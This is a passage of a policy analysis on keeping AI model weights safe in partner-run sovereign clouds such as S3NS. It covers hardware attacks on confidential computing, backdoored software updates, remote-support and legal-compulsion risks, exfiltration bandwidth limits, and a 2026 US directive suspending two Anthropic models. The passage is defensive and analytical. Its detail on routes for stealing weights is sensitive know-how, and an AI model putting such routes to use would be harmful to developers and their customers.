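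AMD's answer is hard to accept, because a buyer who installed the 2021 update for that vulnerability would expect the new key to be safe. But the damage may be limited, since Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan processors, and a model owner can tell its key service to refuse them. Milan processors were still in use in May 2025, when Lugani and Haridas listed them as the basis for one of Google's SEV-SNP services.

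Shen and Qin list several other recent software attacks, including Fabricked and StackWarp, for which AMD issued updates that raise the version number shown in an attestation. A key service can require the new number and withhold keys from any machine that hasn't installed the fix. This is a good reason to use confidential computing even though people keep finding bugs in it, but the check works only while the signing keys are safe.

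### Why an operator with the machines is the hard case

Chip makers expect whoever runs the data centre to guard the hardware. In a partner-run cloud, that is usually the operator, so a developer that distrusts the operator still relies on it to protect the machines, including from the operator itself.

An operator has everything the interposer attacks require. Its technicians may open servers to replace faulty memory, and its administrators control the software on them. It can buy a server of the same model and practise on it for months. KU Leuven names data centre maintenance staff as one route for Battering RAM and large-scale government surveillance as another. The operator also keeps the maintenance records and camera footage that might reveal an attack. With TEE.fail, it would need to succeed only once, because it could use a key from one Intel machine to sign false reports on any other.

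The available remedies mostly assume that the operator is honest. Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain projects now check whether a processor is in a known, secure data centre, or accept only processors on a list. Intel says that platform owners can use certificates to show which machines they control. These checks are useful against an unknown person running a server at home. They don't help a developer who is worried about S3NS or du, because even a perfectly accurate check would only confirm that the processor is in that operator's data centre.

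The goal of confidential computing may also be too modest for valuable weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, whose goal is that an attack by a machine's owner should not be "economically or logically viable". A thousand dollars of equipment is a small expense for stealing a model that cost tens of millions to train. RAND's two highest levels require protected hardware that can withstand physical attacks, and Intel says its memory encryption offers only limited protection against them. To meet those levels on current servers, a developer would also need someone to provide strong physical security.

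The encryption view is still right that confidential computing stops most of the insiders and outside hackers a developer would worry about, while reducing speed by a few percent. Without it, an administrator working from home could copy a running model's weights through the hypervisor, and so could a hacker who stole that administrator's password. When confidential computing runs on up-to-date hardware, a thief would normally have to find a new flaw or combine control of the software with physical access to a server. It does much less against an operator that takes the weights as a company, whether by its own decision or on its government's orders.

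A developer facing that possibility could record the identity of each processor before installation, have its own inspector seal the servers, and require the inspector to be present whenever a technician opens one. It could also put cameras in the room and store the footage abroad. The operator would have to agree to these measures and then follow them, so the developer would still need to choose its operator carefully.

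## Whether updates and remote support give the technology owner a way in

An honest operator with well-guarded machines can still run a program that somebody tampered with before it arrived. The operator didn't write the cloud software, so it needs regular updates and sometimes help from people who know the code. S3NS's supporters think a competent operator can check what it receives. Critics of licensed clouds think the software is too large and changes too fast to check, so the technology owner always keeps a way in.

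The technology owner could get in by hiding code in an update, sending commands over a network connection that its systems keep open to the control plane, or having an engineer talk the local staff through a repair. A hacker who had broken into the technology owner, or a government with power over it, could use the same routes.

| Route | What the operator can see | What the operator can refuse |
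|---|---|---|
| Update with hidden code | The finished program, and at S3NS the source code too | Any version, but it then misses the fixes in that version |
| Live connection | Addresses, times and volumes, and the contents if it can decrypt them | At S3NS, any traffic; on Alloy, nothing short of unplugging the circuits |
| Guided repair | Every command before anyone runs it, and every file before it leaves | Any command, if somebody on the shift understands it |

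### Hidden code in a signed update

The technology owner signs each update with a private key, and the cloud's machines reject anything without a valid signature. This stops an outsider from swapping the file on its way to the data centre, but it doesn't help if the technology owner signs a program that already contains the hidden code.

In 2020 SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion program monitors networks, unknowingly signed and distributed updates containing a back door. Hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence had broken into the system that compiles Orion. Each time the system compiled the program, their tool replaced one source file with a version containing the back door, then restored the original. Up to 18,000 customers installed the altered updates, and the hackers used the back door to break into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The updates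 went out from March, and nobody raised the alarm until December.

S3NS's access to source code would not have helped much against the SolarWinds attack, because the stored source was clean. The back door also waited up to two weeks before it did anything, so running the old and new versions side by side for a day would have shown no difference. The case is good evidence that a signature isn't enough to show that an update is safe. It is weaker evidence about what a determined inspector would miss, because few of SolarWinds's customers examined its updates at all.

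The XZ Utils case of 2024 is a little more encouraging. XZ is a compression tool found in most Linux systems. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years winning the maintainer's trust, then released versions with a back door that worked through the remote login program. Part of the back door's code was only in the release package, not in the public source repository, and the rest was in files that looked like test data. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the back door after about five weeks because logins were taking half a second too long. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux distributions but very few working servers.

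S3NS compares a new version's behaviour with the old one's. Freund found the XZ backdoor when he happened to make the same kind of comparison, but he was lucky that the backdoor's code was slow. XZ was also a volunteer project with one overworked maintainer, so it is weak evidence of how easily someone could plant code at Google.

There were more attacks of this kind in 2026. ANSSI's head, Vincent Strubel, told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that attackers had got inside the development communities of two open-source components, Axios and one that the hearing record calls LightLLM (he may have meant LiteLLM, which passes requests to language models). Even when people catch such an attack quickly, he said, they can't trace everywhere the code has been reused. He complained that software buyers learn less about what is in a product than shoppers do about a sausage, which they can trace back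 to the pig. ANSSI's review of 2025 found that the attacks it handles come increasingly through suppliers, including maintenance and cloud companies.

Poisoned open-source software can also reach the weights without going through the technology owner. If the ministry installs an infected model-serving program in its own account, that program has access to the weights. S3NS's quarantine, as the company describes it, covers Google's updates but not software that customers install themselves.

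### Reviewing 13,700 components a day

Thales's yearly figure implies that S3NS updates about 13,700 components a day, or nearly ten a minute. If all of S3NS's roughly 200 employees did nothing but review them, eight hours a day and seven days a week, each component would get about seven minutes of one person's time. The important figure is therefore the number of components that the automated tools flag for a person to look at.

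Suppose a reverse engineer needs one working day to clear a suspicious component, which is optimistic for a large program. If the tools flag one component in 1,000, S3NS needs about 14 engineers on this work every day. If they flag one in 100, it needs 137, most of the company. If only one component in the whole year is malicious, the engineers would have to examine about 5,000 to find it, even at the lower rate and assuming the tools had flagged it. People tend to check less carefully after a few thousand false alarms.

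The real workload may be much smaller. Assemblée nationale's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (2026), the inquiry's final report, quotes Damien Lucas, head of the French cloud company Scaleway, as saying that his company makes 72 updates a day. If S3NS receives a similar number, five million components would mean about 190 per update. That figure would make sense if Thales counts each copy on each machine. Nobody could closely read 72 updates a day, but a small team could still concentrate on the ones that change the hypervisor or the key system.

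Researchers have made some progress on finding deliberate flaws in finished programs. In *ROSA* (2025), Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues adapted fuzzing, a method that feeds a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs. Their tool looks for an input that resembles ordinary ones but makes the program do something different. They tried it on programs such as file-transfer servers with a secret way to log in. If each of S3NS's components needed an hour of fuzzing, about 570 machines would have to run around the clock, which Thales could afford. But random inputs would not have set off the XZ back door, because it worked only for someone with a particular private key. They also might not set off a function that only a terabyte-sized file activates.

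Reproducible builds would be a better defence against what happened at SolarWinds, because S3NS could confirm that the signed file was built from Google's source code with nothing added. They work at scale for open-source software. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) rebuilt about 710,000 packages from the Nix software collection, and between 69 and 91 percent came out identical, depending on the year. Many of the failures had mundane causes, such as a build date written into the file.

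S3NS has some experience with these tools. Ruget's *Security architecture and inspectability at s3ns.io* describes administration terminals that S3NS based on NixOS, an operating system built around the same collection. Rebuilding Google's cloud code would be a much bigger job, and the code may not compile to identical files outside Google's own build system. A match would also prove only that the binary came from the source, so somebody would still have to find any back door written into the source itself, perhaps disguised as an ordinary mistake.

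Public logs guard against a different danger, that the technology owner sends a special version to one customer. The publisher records a fingerprint of every release in a list that it can add to but can't secretly edit, and machines refuse any program that isn't on the list. Google keeps such a log for the system software of its Pixel phones, and Apple keeps one for Private Cloud Compute. With such a log, a government that wanted to target one French ministry would have to put its code in a version that other people could examine, or leave an unusual entry in the log. S3NS could get part of this benefit without a public log by comparing fingerprints with its German sister company, since both should receive the same releases. The comparison would not reveal the government's code if Google had sent it to both companies.

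New services are harder to check than new versions, because S3NS has no earlier version to compare them with. According to Patience, S3NS introduces services quarterly. The new services include the programs that will store and run models, so the comparison test is least useful for the first release of the software that handles the weights most directly.

### Commands over a live connection

A technology owner with a live connection to the control plane doesn't need hidden code to get in, because the control plane accepts commands from anyone with a valid login. The operator may see only an encrypted connection to a familiar address.

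One stolen credential can expose many organizations, as the 2023 intrusion known as Storm-0558 showed. Hackers who Microsoft said were based in China forged login tokens with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft's email service accepted the tokens for business and government accounts too. The hackers read the mail of more than 500 people at 22 organizations and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The US Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key.

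The State Department noticed the theft before Microsoft did, because the department paid extra for detailed logs and had written its own alert. This is a good reason to give the model owner records that neither the operator nor the technology owner controls.

The hackers in this case read email in a cloud that Microsoft ran itself, so the case doesn't show that a thief could get into PREMI3NS the same way. S3NS controls its own logins, so a key stolen from Google shouldn't work on PREMI3NS. That is a stronger protection than inspecting updates, because S3NS doesn't have to recognize an attack to stop it. On Alloy, the danger of a stolen Oracle credential depends on access rules that Oracle apparently hasn't published.

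### An engineer who tells local staff what to type

When the local staff don't understand a fault, they can send the error messages to the technology owner's engineer, who tells them which commands to run. The engineer doesn't log in, so formally nobody from outside has accessed the machine.

Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain American military computer systems for nearly a decade, the news organization ProPublica reported in July 2025. The engineers weren't allowed into the Defense Department's cloud, so Americans with security clearances, called "digital escorts", entered the commands for them. Some escorts were former soldiers with little programming experience who earned barely more than the minimum wage. Escorts could see every command and had the right to refuse it, but they often couldn't tell whether it was harmful. Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this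 work within days of the story.

ProPublica didn't report that any of these engineers had stolen anything, so the case shows only that they had the opportunity. S3NS's staff should also be much better at the job, because they train on each service before it opens and are used to taking Google's programs apart. But they would call Google only about faults they can't solve themselves.

S3NS has made it difficult for someone providing support to take control of an administration terminal remotely. Ruget explains that nobody can alter the installed system on these terminals, and that each terminal proves what software it started with, using a hardware-signed statement, before it connects to the production machines. These measures would keep remote-control software off the terminals, but they don't check whether the commands entered there are sensible.

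Files sent back to the engineer may be a bigger risk than the commands. If Google asked for a copy of a crashed server's memory, the copy could contain the weights or their key, unless confidential computing protected them. Microsoft first suggested, in September 2023, that the signing key in the Storm-0558 breach had leaked this way, in a crash file that engineers moved to a less protected network. The following March, it said it had found no such file. S3NS could reduce the risk by reproducing the fault in quarantine, where there is no customer data, or by running Google's diagnostic tool itself and sending only a short summary.

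A disconnected site still needs support. Microsoft (2026) advertises large AI models that run on customers' own hardware, even at fully disconnected sites, and promises support for "deployments, updates and operational health". Someone has to carry the updates in, and the customer then has the same problem inspecting them as S3NS does, probably with fewer people.

### When updates are late or stop coming

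Keeping updates in quarantine for longer gives an operator more time to detect hidden code, but it also delays security fixes. A two-week quarantine would have been long enough for SolarWinds's back door to become active. It would also leave the cloud exposed for two weeks to anyone who knows about the flaw being fixed. A hypervisor flaw could let another customer's program break out of its virtual machine and read the weights from memory, and that customer would need no connection to Google.

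Strubel told the inquiry that about 50,000 software vulnerabilities are published a year, that the number has grown by an average of 18 percent annually, and that attackers exploit a third of them on the day of publication. The last figure is hard to believe, because it would mean that attackers exploit over 16,000 flaws a year on the day they are published. He probably meant a third of the flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, a much smaller group. For serious flaws, even a day's delay in patching can still matter.

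Installing every update immediately also carries a risk. On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but airlines had already grounded planes and hospitals had to cancel operations. Strubel said France suffered relatively little, partly because it depended less on CrowdStrike.

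The CrowdStrike crash was an accident, and nobody lost any data, but it showed that an update can stop machines around the world faster than people can react. Many customers had chosen to delay new versions of the CrowdStrike program. Their computers crashed anyway because the faulty file contained detection data, which their delay settings didn't cover. S3NS's right to refuse updates therefore has to include data and settings as well as programs, but its technical director, Victor Vuillard, speaks only of opening binaries.

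If the updates stopped, the cloud would keep running, at least for a while. SecNumCloud requires an operator to be able to maintain the service with its own skills but, according to the Assemblée nationale report, does not require protection against the loss of updates. Estimates of how long an operator could safely continue vary widely, and most come from people with a commercial interest.

- Lucas said he had heard that some hybrid clouds imagined running for a year without fixes from their American partners. He didn't name them, and he didn't believe it. Scaleway competes with these clouds.
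- Philippe Limantour of Microsoft France said that it would be a matter of half-years before the risks became really serious. An attacker usually has to get through ten or twenty small steps, he argued, and blocking one of them is enough. Microsoft licenses its software to partner-run clouds.
- Strubel gave no number. He said that the situation would quickly become untenable if Europe as a whole lost its updates.
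- Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, doubted that an operator could guarantee good security even for six months, since attackers now exploit new flaws within days or hours.

None of them described a test in which an operator had gone without updates for months. Limantour is right that most flaws don't lead directly to the weights, but he estimates how long it takes for risks in general to become serious. A single unpatched hypervisor flaw could be serious for a model owner in the first week. Lucas counts 72 updates a day but says only some of them are security fixes, so the count is weaker evidence than it seems.

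Scaleway's *SecNumCloud* adds that a cut-off would deprive a cloud on licensed foreign software of all new features, and recommends open-source software instead. Open source has an advantage here because fixes are public and an operator can install them without anyone's permission. S3NS could do the same for the open-source parts of its own cloud, but it would have to maintain Google's code without Google's help. Outsiders know less about flaws in that code, which would give S3NS some protection until someone found one.

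S3NS could at least try to write its own fixes, because it has Google's source code. TechRadar's *Microsoft and SAP sign deal to keep EU cloud running* reports that Delos, a German cloud on Microsoft's software, has gained the legal right to use the code it needs in an emergency. Google has also promised code to customers of its ordinary cloud if it ever has to interrupt the service, but its representative admitted to the inquiry that continuing alone would not be simple. The operator also needs engineers who know the code well enough to change a hypervisor without breaking it. Those engineers are harder to get than the code, and the operator would have to find them before the emergency.

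The developer's own precautions could shorten the time further. If its key service releases keys only to machines with the latest security version, as it should, the cloud's machines will fail the check soon after the updates stop. The ministry's model would then run only until its next restart, unless the developer relaxed the rule.

### Getting the weights out of the building

If hidden code gets through quarantine and finds the ministry's model in memory, it still has to get the weights to Google. It must send them across the cloud's internal network to a machine with an outside connection, and then past the operator's monitoring equipment.

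The operator has a real advantage here because it can restrict network connections without understanding the code. It can let the machines that hold weights connect only to a short list of internal addresses. In 2021 the American cybersecurity agency CISA told Senator Ron Wyden that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections from Orion servers would have neutralized the SolarWinds back door, and that some networks with such a firewall had escaped further intrusion. CISA added that this doesn't work against every kind of attack and isn't practical for every agency. A region that sells cloud services to the public can't block all its outgoing traffic, but it could block all outgoing traffic from the layer under the ministry's model, where Google's software runs.

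Where connections have to stay open, limiting how much data they can carry slows the theft of weights. At one megabit per second, copying a terabyte of weights takes about three months. RAND advises defenders to assume that a thief needs only a tenth of the file, which would take nine days, so the limit has to be tighter or somebody has to monitor the connection. Under RAND's suggested cap of 5 percent of the weights' size per year, copying a tenth would take two years.

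The model's answers also leave the building, and no firewall can block them. If the ministry received 100,000 answers a day of three kilobytes each, they would total 300 megabytes. Code that replaced every answer with pieces of the model would need about nine years to send a terabyte at that rate, and the ministry's staff would notice on the first day that the answers were gibberish. Code that hid a few bits in each answer would take far longer.

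The 32-byte key is small enough to leak in a single answer or a single request for an internet address. Someone inside the operator could use the key because they can get the encrypted file, but Google would have no file to decrypt. Google would have one if the ministry kept an encrypted backup in Google's ordinary cloud, so the developer's contract should forbid that.

Someone also has to monitor the operator that controls outgoing traffic. european.cloud's *Delos Cloud*, a short profile of the German service, states that the German cybersecurity agency BSI monitors and controls the traffic that leaves it. If it does so in practice, a model owner gets a check on Delos's own staff as well as on Microsoft. S3NS's own monitoring equipment can't provide that check on S3NS's staff.

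Outbound controls can't stop code that only alters the model or shuts it down, because that code doesn't need to send any data out. S3NS could limit the damage by installing each update in one of its three data centres first and waiting before updating the others. That would contain a faulty update like CrowdStrike's, but not code set to act on the same date everywhere.

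## Which governments can compel which party

A government can order a company within its legal reach to hand over a file or stop a service, instead of hiding code in an update. Buyers of partner-run clouds mostly worry about orders from the US government, but a developer whose weights are stored in one has at least as much reason to worry about orders from the government of the country where the data centre is located.

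### Two American laws

The CLOUD Act of 2018 grew out of a dispute over a customer's emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. American prosecutors had a warrant for them, but Microsoft argued that the warrant didn't apply abroad. As the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* explains, Congress changed the law before the Supreme Court could decide, which made the case moot.

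A provider of communications, storage or computing services now has to hand over customer data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is. According to Inside Privacy's *Department of Justice releases white paper on CLOUD Act*, the Justice Department says this applies only to companies that were already under US jurisdiction. A European company can be under US jurisdiction if it does enough business in the United States. To read a stored file, prosecutors generally need a judge to find probable cause that it contains evidence of a crime. If an order conflicts with foreign law, the department expects American courts to weigh both countries' interests.

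A warrant for model weights would be unusual. The US Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) presents the CLOUD Act as a tool against terrorism, the sexual exploitation of children and other serious crimes. A user's questions to a model could be evidence in such a case, but the weights rarely would be, unless somebody had stolen them. In a theft case, the Act might help an American developer.

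Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of non-Americans abroad without a warrant. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) explains that it also compels American "electronic communication service providers" to help. A court approves the programme once a year but doesn't approve each target. In 2024 Congress widened the definition of a provider to include most service companies with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. The agencies can demand whatever assistance the collection needs, and the company must keep it secret.

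FISA Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, a day after the House of Representatives rejected a short extension. However, IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that a court order from March allows collection until March 2027. Providers still have to comply, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), and in early December Congress was still arguing about renewal. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* adds that he wanted a quick renewal so that companies don't start refusing to comply.

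The US government hardly needs either law to get an American developer's weights, because it can demand them from the developer within the United States. The two laws matter more for users' prompts, a European developer's weights, and a version of a model that a ministry has fine-tuned on its own files.

### Control without a login

Swire (2020), in *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control*, points out that control has replaced location as the deciding factor. American courts define control in different ways. Some ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain the data, while others ask whether it could obtain the data in practice. According to the article's abstract, past cases fit on a graph whose axes are legal control over the evidence and day-to-day control.

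Google would have little legal right to data in PREMI3NS and little practical ability to reach it. It has a minority share in S3NS, but a small shareholder has no general right to the files of a company's customers. If the barrier works as ANSSI and S3NS describe it, Google has no login either. If a prosecutor asked Google for the ministry's files, Google would probably refer them to S3NS.

The prosecutor might answer that Google writes the software and could write an update that fetches the files. In 2016, the FBI got a similar court order requiring Apple to write software to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful. An order to Google would also be harder to carry out. The FBI already had the phone, but S3NS would have to let the update into its cloud, and an American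 judge can't easily make a French company do that.

Section 702 is the more worrying law for S3NS's customers, because an order would be secret and the duty to assist is broad. Google is a covered provider for Gmail and its own cloud. It is an open legal question whether an agency could use that status to make Google tamper with software for another company's cloud. S3NS's quarantine is a reasonable precaution in case it could.

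Oracle is in a weaker position to refuse, because its remote management of Alloy probably gives it practical access to at least some machines. Its contract may forbid it from taking customers' data, but a court that looks at practical ability could still find that it controls the data. Oracle also seems to fit the 2024 wording of Section 702, since its engineers have access to equipment that stores communications.

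Encryption would limit what Oracle could hand over. The CLOUD Act doesn't give prosecutors a new power to make companies decrypt data, so if the customer kept the key elsewhere, Oracle might have only ciphertext to give them. This arrangement wouldn't protect a model while it was running.

A wholly local operator that does no business in the United States is the hardest for American prosecutors to reach, because they would have to ask its government for help under a treaty. But many large European companies do business there. OVHcloud has an American subsidiary, and Thales owns the American security company Imperva. An American subsidiary doesn't automatically bring its foreign parent under US jurisdiction, but it gives prosecutors an argument for it.

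Other countries can create the same problem. In 2025 a court in Ontario upheld an order for OVHcloud to hand over subscriber data from servers in France, Britain and Australia, although the company said French law barred it from complying directly. A buyer who has excluded every American company may still have an operator with offices in a dozen countries, where police could seek similar orders.

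### SecNumCloud's answer to foreign law

SecNumCloud's ownership rules are meant to settle this question. The operator must have its registered office, head office and main establishment in the European Union. Non-European shareholders may each own at most 24 percent of the capital and voting rights, and at most 39 percent together. Non-European suppliers must also have no technical means of obtaining customers' data. Google could therefore own up to 24 percent of S3NS, but S3NS's qualification would be at risk if Google had a working administrator account.

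In a written answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the French government says the qualification provides that operators are not subject to the extraterritorial laws of countries outside the EU. The prime minister's circular of 5 February 2026 includes immunity from such laws in its definition of digital sovereignty, according to Mondaq (2026).

The best evidence that ownership matters came from Microsoft. On 10 June 2025, Anton Carniaux, its director of public and legal affairs in France, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. The senators asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the American government without French consent. He said he could not, but that this had never happened. He was describing clouds that Microsoft runs itself, where it has access to the data and is subject to US courts. His answer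 supports the case for a local operator and is not evidence against S3NS.

The testimony had some effect on French politics. A French Senate report on a later bill says the inquiry highlighted the risk that foreign authorities could intercept public data. Under the bill, local governments would also have to use a trusted cloud. Its first version would have required public buyers to exclude foreign extraterritorial laws in their contracts, according to a French National Assembly report.

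SecNumCloud removes the easiest legal route to the data, an order to an American company that already has it, but "immunity" is too strong a word. An American court decides for itself whether it has jurisdiction over a company, and ANSSI's qualification doesn't bind it. A French law of 1968 forbids companies to give certain information to foreign authorities outside treaty channels, but the US Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that this law doesn't stop American courts from ordering disclosure. The ownership caps don't address the operator's own business in the United States. None of this protects against an intelligence agency that breaks in.

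France has nevertheless made the qualification central to its rules for sensitive state data. Decree 2026-272, signed on 14 April 2026, covers state administrations, their operators and six named public interest groups, such as the digital health agency. Digital Policy Alert's *Decree No. 2026-272 on sensitive data protection in cloud services* (2026) reports that providers need an ANSSI qualification or a European equivalent, and that the requirements include protection against unauthorized access by foreign authorities. Existing projects can get an exemption for one year at a time until a compliant French offer exists, and for up to 18 months after that. A model that a French ministry has fine-tuned on such data would presumably count as sensitive data. The decree protects this data for the state's benefit, so it does not help a foreign developer that wants protection from the state.

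### Orders from the host state

The operator can't contest jurisdiction when its own government gives the order. French prosecutors and investigating judges can require an organization to hand over information relevant to a case. Anyone who knows the key to encrypted data that may have been used in a crime and refuses to hand it over risks three years in prison and a €270,000 fine. If the developer keeps the key, S3NS can't hand it over, but S3NS runs the server, so investigators could ask it for a copy of the server's memory instead.

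Since a 2023 reform, the French government can also requisition people, goods and services when something threatens activities essential to the life of the nation. It would have difficulty justifying using this emergency power to copy an American company's model, but could more easily justify using it to keep a model running if hospitals depended on it and the developer had asked S3NS to turn it off.

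Gulf governments may not need a formal order. The Emirates Investment Authority, a state fund, owns about half of du, and Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns more than 60 percent of stc. A phone call from a ministry to the chairman might be enough, and that would be harder for the developer to discover or challenge than a court order. The French state also owns about a quarter of Thales, but a French company can contest an order before independent courts and has a reputation with foreign customers to protect.

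Host-state orders are usually a minor concern for the customer's own data. If an Emirati ministry stores benefit claims in du's cloud, the Emirati government would learn little from an order to du that it couldn't learn by asking the ministry. But the government doesn't have the American developer's weights, and it might want them for a national AI programme. It needs only one copy, which it can keep using after the contract ends.

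Many of the usual protections against insiders also fail against a lawful order. Vetting selects administrators who follow the rules, which include obeying a secret order. Requiring approval from two local employees doesn't help, because both have to obey. An approver in another country could refuse, which is a good reason for the developer, rather than the partner, to employ that person.

Most of the developer's remedies apply only after the weights have been copied. It could sue for breach of contract, or claim compensation if an investment treaty covers the case, but neither would undo the copying. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025 that would create data centres governed by another country's law, sometimes called data embassies. The idea is promising for weights because the host state would commit in advance not to use its own powers. The developer would still have to trust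 the state to keep that commitment in a crisis.

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model from its provider, through an interface or other technical means, to evaluate it. The Commission therefore doesn't need to get the weights secretly from the operator.

### Export controls after the diffusion rule

The developer's own government may object to the hosting before any foreign government gets involved. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to most countries. The requirement would have covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it.

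That left no general licence requirement for model weights as such. Older rules still restrict dealing with sanctioned organizations and helping certain military and intelligence users. Published weights are generally outside export control, because the rules don't cover technology that anyone can obtain.

If the government restored the control, a developer could upload encrypted weights to a French cloud without the upload counting as an export, but might need a licence before its key service approved the first restart. Under current US export rules, sending properly encrypted technology abroad doesn't count as an export, but releasing the key can. This exemption applies only if the technology stays encrypted from end to end and the sender doesn't deliberately store it in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo.

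Washington has more influence over operators today through its control of chip exports. Since 2023 it has required licences for advanced AI chips bound for the Gulf, but not for those bound for France, although The National reported in 2026 that Washington had decided to raise the Emirates' export status. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Such conditions can cover who works in a data centre and which customers it serves, so they may protect a developer's weights more than the developer's own contract does.

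These rules may tighten again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push to add stricter chip controls to the year-end defence bill, after a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government can also control individual models without issuing a general rule. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company received an export control directive on 12 June. The directive required it to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic turned both models off for every customer, which it said was the only way to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed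 available.

According to Anthropic, the letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. The company understood that somebody had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but considered the finding too minor to justify a recall. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department's directive and calls it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Later that month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic then announced that the department had lifted the controls and said it would begin restoring access the next day. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* quotes both posts.

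The diffusion rule would have covered sending the weights abroad. The directive went further and stopped people from using a model whose weights they never received. It barred foreign governments, among others, according to *US Govt Orders Anthropic To Suspend Foreign Access*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*.

A partner-run cloud would have given the ministry only partial protection. The order went to the model owner, so it made no difference who ran the data centre. If the ministry's model had been running in S3NS's cloud with Anthropic holding the key, Anthropic would have had to refuse the next request to unlock the weights, though the running copy might have continued until its next restart. The key service that protects the weights from the operator also gives the developer's government a way to switch the model off.

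S3NS could in theory have kept the copy running, since an American letter to Anthropic doesn't directly bind a French company, but this would have been unwise. The US claims that its export rules apply to controlled technology abroad, and a company that breaks them can lose access to American suppliers. S3NS needs Google's updates and Nvidia's chips. If the French government had then requisitioned the model, S3NS would have had to disobey one of the two governments.

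The episode is strong evidence that the US government can stop a model within hours and without a public hearing, but weaker evidence that it would cut off a whole cloud. The directive concerned two new models and ended within weeks, and an order for Google to stop supplying S3NS would hurt an allied government and an American company's sales. Still, a ministry that relies on one closed American model should have a second model ready, preferably one whose weights it already has.

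### What European buyers now test for

The European Commission's procurement rules treat the risk of a cut-off separately from the risk to data. On 17 April 2026, the Commission awarded a six-year contract, worth €180 million according to The Next Web's *EU awards its €180 million sovereign cloud contract to four European providers* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026) lists the winners as STACKIT, Scaleway, a group led by Post Telecom with OVHcloud, and a group led by the Belgian company Proximus that uses S3NS and the French AI developer Mistral.

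The Commission scored the bidders on a scale from SEAL-0 to SEAL-4. Winners had to reach at least SEAL-2, which means the service follows EU law without customers having to add their own technical protection for their data. The Proximus group got SEAL-2. The other three reached SEAL-3, which also requires that non-European suppliers can't disrupt the service. No bidder had to reach SEAL-4, which requires a European supply chain down to the chips. arc42's *EU CSF* explains that a bidder's overall level is its lowest result on any objective in the framework, so the Proximus group's SEAL-2 doesn't mean S3NS was weak on every objective.

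This seems a fair judgment of S3NS. The Commission accepted that a European operator can protect data on Google's technology, but not that it is as safe from disruption as a company that writes its own software. But the scale is of little use for the developer's problem, because a cloud could reach SEAL-4 and still have an operator whose staff can copy every model in it.

Germany's BSI published its own criteria, called C3A, ten days later, and they are more specific about a cut-off. heise online's *BSI defines when a cloud is truly sovereign* reports that a provider must be able to disconnect from its non-European supplier without losing availability or confidentiality, and must test this at least once a year. A successful test would be better evidence than French witnesses' estimates of how long a cloud can last without updates, though a short test can't show what happens after six months.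 The BSI's vice president, Thomas Caspers, concedes that nobody will be able to run such clouds completely decoupled for years. C3A isn't binding in itself, but a law or a tender can make it so.

CISPE, an association of European cloud companies, thinks C3A is too lenient towards American suppliers. heise online's *Criticism of BSI framework* reports its objection that the main provider must be under European control, while a subcontractor needs only a registered main branch in Germany or the EU. An American company's subsidiary would qualify as a subcontractor and could still be subject to the CLOUD Act. The provider must analyse this risk every year but doesn't have to reduce it. CISPE also says that only projects on the scale of Delos could meet the requirement for a daily copy of the source code, so the rules would favour clouds built on American software.

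CISPE's members compete with those clouds, but its point about subcontractors is sound, at least where the subcontractor can log in. Its complaint about source code is less convincing, because an operator without the code can't repair the software in an emergency. Luise Kranich of the BSI replied that complete self-sufficiency is neither possible nor desirable, and that the aim is to make dependence controllable. She also defended showing the draft to American companies first, arguing that if they had said they could meet it easily, the BSI would have known it wasn't strict enough.

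One C3A criterion requires a provider to be able to hand over its operations, with the necessary materials and staff, to the German federal authorities in a military emergency. An American developer's weights on the provider's servers would then come under those authorities too. Another criterion requires everyone with physical or logical access to the provider's systems to be an EU citizen living in the EU. A directive like the one of 12 June would bar nearly all of those people from the model, so the operator could not keep the model running and satisfy both governments.

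## What other partner-run clouds have shown, from Germany and China to Bleu and Delos

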